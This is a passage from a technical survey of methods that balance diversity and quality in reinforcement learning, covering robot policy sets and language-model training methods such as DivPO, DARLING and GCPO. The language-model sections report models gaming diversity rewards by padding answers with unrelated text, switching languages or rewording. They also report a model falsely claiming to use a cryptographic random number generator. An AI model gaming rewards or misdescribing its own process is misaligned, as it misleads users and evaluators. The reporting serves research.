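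The players also differed less when they searched longer. In 3,233 standard openings, the team proposed an average of 2.45 different moves when each player examined 400 continuations, the number used in training, but only 1.65 when each examined 100,000. Either strong play allows less variety, or the diversity reward produced differences that depend on the search length used in training.

### Larger changes and other methods

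A reward floor may exclude the policies that would help most after a drastic change. If a robot loses a leg, the best gait may be one that would have earned a poor reward before the damage. SMERL's theory of robustness does not cover such cases, because it applies only to changes after which the best policy is one that was already nearly optimal.

The results in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* fit this explanation. The paper compared SMERL and other mutual-information methods with evolutionary methods such as MAP-Elites, which have no reward floor. The tests changed gravity or weakened one of the robot's legs. When the changes were below 50%, the best evolutionary methods and the mutual-information methods performed about equally well. An evolutionary method was best in ten of the 12 most extreme cases. With gravity at a quarter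 of its normal strength, one evolutionary method lost at most 40% of its performance, while the mutual-information methods lost at least 60%.

However, evolutionary methods can store up to 1,024 policies, so some of their advantage may come from having more policies to choose from. The researchers tested every policy 100 times in each changed environment. Testing a full collection this way takes more than 100,000 episodes per environment, which is possible in a fast simulator but not on a damaged robot.

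*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* tested QDAC and other methods, including several evolutionary ones, on altered robots and surroundings. No method did best in every test. QDAC kept a simulated humanoid walking when it had no control over its left knee, although an evolutionary method did better in that test overall. QDAC did better than DOMiNO and SMERL when ground friction increased or decreased.

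*AutoQD* (2025) counts how many policies in a set still reach 90% or 70% of the original best return after the robot's mass changes. Many do not, but the paper argues that this is expected because the set needs only some policies that adapt much better than the rest. That standard is reasonable if the robot can easily and safely try many policies. If each failure could break the robot, a set with one good policy among 100 may be less useful than a single policy that usually works.

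### Physical robots

*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* transferred a diverse set of skills from simulation to Solo12, a small four-legged robot. The robot had to reach a target behind a box 1.4 metres wide and 18 centimetres high. The paper set the optimality ratio at 0.9 for reaching the target, 0.8 for smooth and safe movement, and 0.7 for style. The robot jumped onto the box with some of the resulting skills and went around it to the left or right with others.

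These solutions are clearly different, and they worked on a real robot. A motion-capture system provided the robot's position, and the researchers provided the box's. They didn't block one of the routes to test whether the robot could switch to another, so the experiment shows that diverse skills can transfer from simulation to a real robot, but not that they make the robot more robust.

In the latest robot result, Li and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on ringing a bell and pressing a stapler under changed conditions. They added distracting objects, changed the tabletop background or altered the lighting. Their training method, which gives a diversity bonus only for successful runs, led to an average success rate of 73.3%, compared with 64.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot used only one policy, so choosing the best of several cannot explain the gain.

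With 20 trials per condition, these rates amount to 88 successes out of 120, compared with 77. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In simulated tests of two robot controllers, average success under changed conditions also rose, from 48.1% to 53.4% for one and from 71.1% to 73.1% for the other. For the second controller, a simpler adjustment that let training raise the probability of promising actions faster reached 72.6%.

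It is also unclear why the bonus helps. Different lighting doesn't stop the robot from pressing a stapler the usual way, so it has no obvious need for an alternative. Varied practice may instead have exposed the policy to more situations, making it less sensitive to visual changes.

### What a set shows about ordinary training

A diverse set can reveal solutions that ordinary training did not find. RSPO found such solutions in Monster-Hunt, where repeated runs of PPO learned only to eat apples. On Solo12, the expert policy trained without a diversity reward never went around the box, although detours were possible within the limits on reward.

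A diverse near-optimal set does not show how likely ordinary training is to reach each solution. The diversity reward pushes policies towards rare behaviour, so how often a behaviour appears in the set is unrelated to how often ordinary runs produce it. If three of DOMiNO's ten walkers balance on one leg, that doesn't mean an ordinary run has a 30% chance of learning to do so. Ordinary training may never end at some of these policies, because training on extrinsic reward alone would keep improving them.

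Estimating that chance requires many ordinary runs. If training reaches a solution one time in ten, ten runs will all miss it 35% of the time. The chance can also change with the starting conditions. When Zahavy and colleagues started AlphaZero's practice games from a set of difficult chess puzzles, without showing it the answers, the share it solved rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. The same algorithm could learn the solutions, but its usual practice games had given it little opportunity to do so.

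A single diverse set can also understate how many solutions a task has. When Braun and colleagues used DOMiNO to train policies that press buttons with a robot arm, all the policies from one run often used the same part of the arm, while other runs used different parts. Looking at only one run would have missed most of the variety, even though that run had a diversity reward.

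## How is the same trade-off handled when training language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and a whole answer is one episode. But researchers usually want variety among one model's answers to the same question, rather than among separate policies. Someone who asks five times for a story idea would like five different ideas, and someone with a hard problem can let the model try several approaches and keep an answer that passes a check. Most methods for training models to give varied answers therefore sample a group of answers and compare them with one another.

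### Why reward training narrows the answers

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. The reward comes either from a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a reward gives the model no incentive to keep producing different answers. If two answers earn the same reward, a model that always gives the first does as well as one that varies between them.

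A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its original version. The best probability for each answer is then proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.1, an answer that earns 0.5 more than another becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to it as before. Equally good answers keep their original ratio, so the penalty can't add variety that the original model lacked. Raising β preserves more variety, but it also preserves the original model's faults.

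A model's answers can become less varied even when they all earn exactly the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns from its own samples, so an answer it gives slightly more often receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. A rare answer soon stops appearing in the samples and receives no reinforcement. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, several standard algorithms will probably concentrate almost all the probability on one strategy, defined as a group of answers that training makes more or less likely together. It also proves that a fixed penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with β.

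Researchers often measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that the later stages of standard training add little to pass@1 but greatly reduce pass@k for large k.

### A quality bar in place of a reward floor

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes how the examples a model learns from are chosen. In preference training, each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Usually, the preferred answer is the highest-scoring one and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one. In DivPO, the preferred answer is the most unusual one above a quality threshold, and the rejected answer is the most common one below a second threshold.

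Suppose a model suggests pets for a small flat, and we use one of DivPO's measures of unusualness, a low probability under the model.

| Answer | Quality | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 60% |
| Goldfish | 9 | 25% |
| Gecko | 8 | 5% |
| Large dog | 3 | 8% |
| Tiger | 0 | 2% |

An answer can be preferred if its score is within an adjustable distance ρ of the top of the range, and rejected if it is within ρ of the bottom.

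| ρ | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cat | Tiger |
| 10% | Goldfish | Tiger |
| 30% | Gecko | Large dog |

Without a bar, the tiger would be the most unusual answer. At ρ = 30%, the upper bar is the lowest score plus 0.7 times the range. This has the same form as a reward floor measured from a reference policy, with α = 0.7. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes a version that uses the top and bottom quarters of the scores instead. In this example, that version would prefer the goldfish and reject the large dog. Both kinds of bar depend on the sampled answers, so the best of five answers passes even if all five are bad.

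The quality bar applies to individual answers, much as SMERL's switch applies to individual episodes. It determines which answers the model is trained to favour, but it doesn't guarantee the trained model's average quality. When Lanchantin and colleagues used DivPO's keywords to generate one-paragraph stories, raising ρ from 10% to 50% increased the number of distinct words from 737 to 921 and lowered the quality score from 0.1625 to 0.1528. The original model had 766 distinct words and a score of 0.1609, so the stories at ρ = 10% scored higher than the original model's but were less varied.

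In a task that asked for five words to use in a story, DivPO at ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than ordinary preference training, with a 6.4% lower quality score. In another task, the model invented people with a name, a home city and a job. On average, 54% of these details were unique with DivPO, compared with 9% after ordinary preference training and 24% for the original model. Every validly formatted answer earned the same reward in that task, so varying the details did not lower the reward.

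However, these measures depend mostly on wording. "Sea" and "ocean" count as different even if they lead to the same story, and an improbable answer may be a common idea in unusual wording.

### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, compare meanings instead. Their method, DARLING, trains a classifier to judge whether two answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's difference is the share of the other answers in its group that say something else, and its reward is

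quality × difference

Suppose the model suggests a cat three times in different words, a gecko once and a tiger once. The last column instead adds the two scores, with the difference score weighted by 25.

| Answer | Quality | Difference | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (each of three) | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Gecko | 8 | 1 | 8 | 33 |
| Tiger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

If the weight on diversity is large enough, the sum ranks the tiger above the cats. This can't happen with the product, because it is zero for any answer with zero quality, however different that answer is.

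Multiplying quality by diversity can still rank a poor answer above excellent ones. If the group contains four cats and a large dog, each cat scores 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the dog scores 3 × 1 = 3. A hard floor at 7 would exclude the dog. *Creative Priming* (2026) tests a compromise that passes quality through a soft threshold before multiplying. With a threshold of 7 and a temperature of 1, a quality of 10 becomes 0.95 and a quality of 3 becomes 0.02, so each cat scores 0.24 and the dog 0.02.

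The product also depends on where zero falls on the quality scale, as DOMiNO's optimality ratio does. Adding 10 to every quality score in the table would give the tiger a product of 10 × 1 = 10, the same as each cat's 20 × 0.5.

Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them once Li and colleagues had put both on the same scale. On a test of general instructions, the win rate was 53.2% with adding and 55.2% with multiplying. On creative writing, adding was ahead by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. They chose multiplication mainly because it needs no rescaling or weight.

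The main comparison used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's. The last column shows the number of answers with distinct meanings in repeated samples.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality alone | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
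| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

GRPO, a standard algorithm, samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, but DARLING skips this step. GRPO without the division reached 52.6% and 2.28 distinct answers, so removing the division explains more than half of the gain in quality. Removing it can't explain the gain in diversity by itself, but it is still necessary, because DARLING gave only 3.35 distinct answers with the division restored.

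DARLING also improved results on competition mathematics, where quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a model with four billion parameters, average pass@1 rose from 23.4% with GRPO to 26.9% with DARLING, and pass@128 rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. GRPO's pass@128 was slightly above the original model's 50.2%, so reward training doesn't always reduce success over many attempts.

### Rewording and padding

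A model's answers can look varied without offering new ideas. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the instruction-trained model did about as well on quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, the model learned to follow its solution with remarks about how hard the problem was, or to switch languages. Its pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below that of GRPO with no diversity reward.

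A semantic classifier is harder to exploit, but DARLING's agreed with people on only 78% of test pairs. Some of DARLING's variety is also doubtful. When asked to pick a number, the larger trained model gave 53 in two of four answers, with different claims about using a cryptographic random number generator, which a model that only writes text can't do. When asked for a single shop and no reasoning, it recommended the same brand twice with different reasons. Li and colleagues consider these repeats meaningfully distinct, but the repeated recommendation wouldn't help someone who wanted another shop.

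Diversity rewards based on determinants can also encourage padding. DQO, the method that Chen and colleagues tested on city recommendations, adds the logarithm of a determinant to the reward. It compares answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When the reward checked only the final answer to a mathematics question, the model solved the problem and then wrote about something unrelated. Chen and colleagues tried giving less diversity reward to text unlike the question, but the model then followed a correct answer about Bobby's lunch breaks with a new problem about Bobby's dog. They eventually fixed this with a reward model that scores the whole response.

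DQO adds the identity matrix to the similarity matrix so that duplicate answers don't produce a logarithm of zero. The identity matrix's weight also affects the balance between diversity and quality. On an instruction task, reducing it to a tenth of its usual value raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96 but lowered quality from 6.56 to 3.44.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes variety in meaning, sentence form and style. Which of these a determinant captures depends on the embedding. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses standard text measures only for evaluation, because a model could exploit them if they were part of the reward. Its reward combines a hard quality constraint with a judge model's assessment of genre, style, tone and named characters. A model could still earn part of that reward by renaming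 the characters while keeping the same plot.

### Rewarding rare correct solutions

For questions with checkable answers, several methods from 2026 reward a solution for being different only if it is correct. *DSDR* (2026) adds a bonus for differing from the other solutions, which also provides GRPO with a training signal when every answer in a group is correct.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a larger language model to group attempts by their overall plan, ignoring differences in notation or wording. They then divide each attempt's learning signal by the size of its group, raised to a power between 0 and 1. Suppose four of five attempts at a quadratic equation succeed, three by the formula and one by factoring. GRPO gives each success a signal of +0.5 and the failure −2. With a power of 1, the signal for each formula solution falls to 0.17 and the signal for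 the factoring solution stays at 0.5.

The division also applies to failures. If the failed attempt also used the formula, its penalty shrinks from −2 to −0.5, but a failed attempt that used an unusual method keeps the full −2. The rule could therefore discourage a model from trying unusual methods it hasn't yet mastered.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model trained with this method had an average pass@k of 0.335 from k = 1 to 256, compared with 0.273 after standard training and 0.302 for the original model. On a harder set of mathematics questions, it only matched the original model's 0.291.

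*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* instead keeps the total reward fixed. Its method, GCPO, scales each answer's embedding by its reward, so wrong answers have length zero and add nothing to the determinant. It then divides the group's reward among the correct answers according to how much each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could be added. If three answers are correct, two identical and the third unrelated, the total reward is 3. With the method's scale factor set to 1, the identical answers get 0.92 each and the third gets 1.16.

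Because the total reward is fixed, making a group of answers more varied doesn't increase it. But a correct answer can still get a larger share by looking different, so padding might still raise its reward. In the paper's tests, removing the link between diversity and correctness reduced pass@1 from 49.0% to 43.6%, while replacing the fixed total with an added bonus reduced it only to 48.2%. Tying diversity to correctness therefore seems to matter more than fixing the total.

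These methods can only reward strategies that appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues address this with Mesh Learning, which uses another model to generate several strategies for each training question and then keeps any one from dominating. It raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over other training methods.

### How narrow current models are

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. A model that gives the same correct solution half the time and fails otherwise has a pass@8 of 99.6%. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore built ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. They measure the chance that two correct answers to the same question are different solutions.

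In October 2026 they reported that this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons when they trained a three-billion-parameter model with three standard algorithms on five kinds of task. In the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

Seven leading commercial and open models were nearly always correct on the first three difficulty levels, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. For the most varied small model, the figure was 57%, but it answered only 27% of its questions correctly. More attempts helped little, as GPT-5.6 Sol produced between one and four distinct solutions in 512 attempts at Python problems that had several hundred on average. Combining two different models covered more solutions than either alone, because they favour different ones.

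D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a remedy, Re:Max, that resembles the archive in MAP-Elites. It stores one example of each correct solution found during training and trains the model equally on all of them, so the model can retain a rare solution even if it doesn't reappear in the samples. On the easiest level, a small model trained this way had a 90% higher pass@8 and 1.9 times the effective number of solutions compared with one trained using a standard algorithm. Earlier diversity methods, including *SetPO* (2026), which rewards answers that are similar in meaning to few others, helped on some tasks but not consistently.

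d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. They took eight answers from a model, removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any answer still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left. Replay can't preserve a solution that the model never finds, though, and a count of solutions treats a costly or risky one the same as any other.
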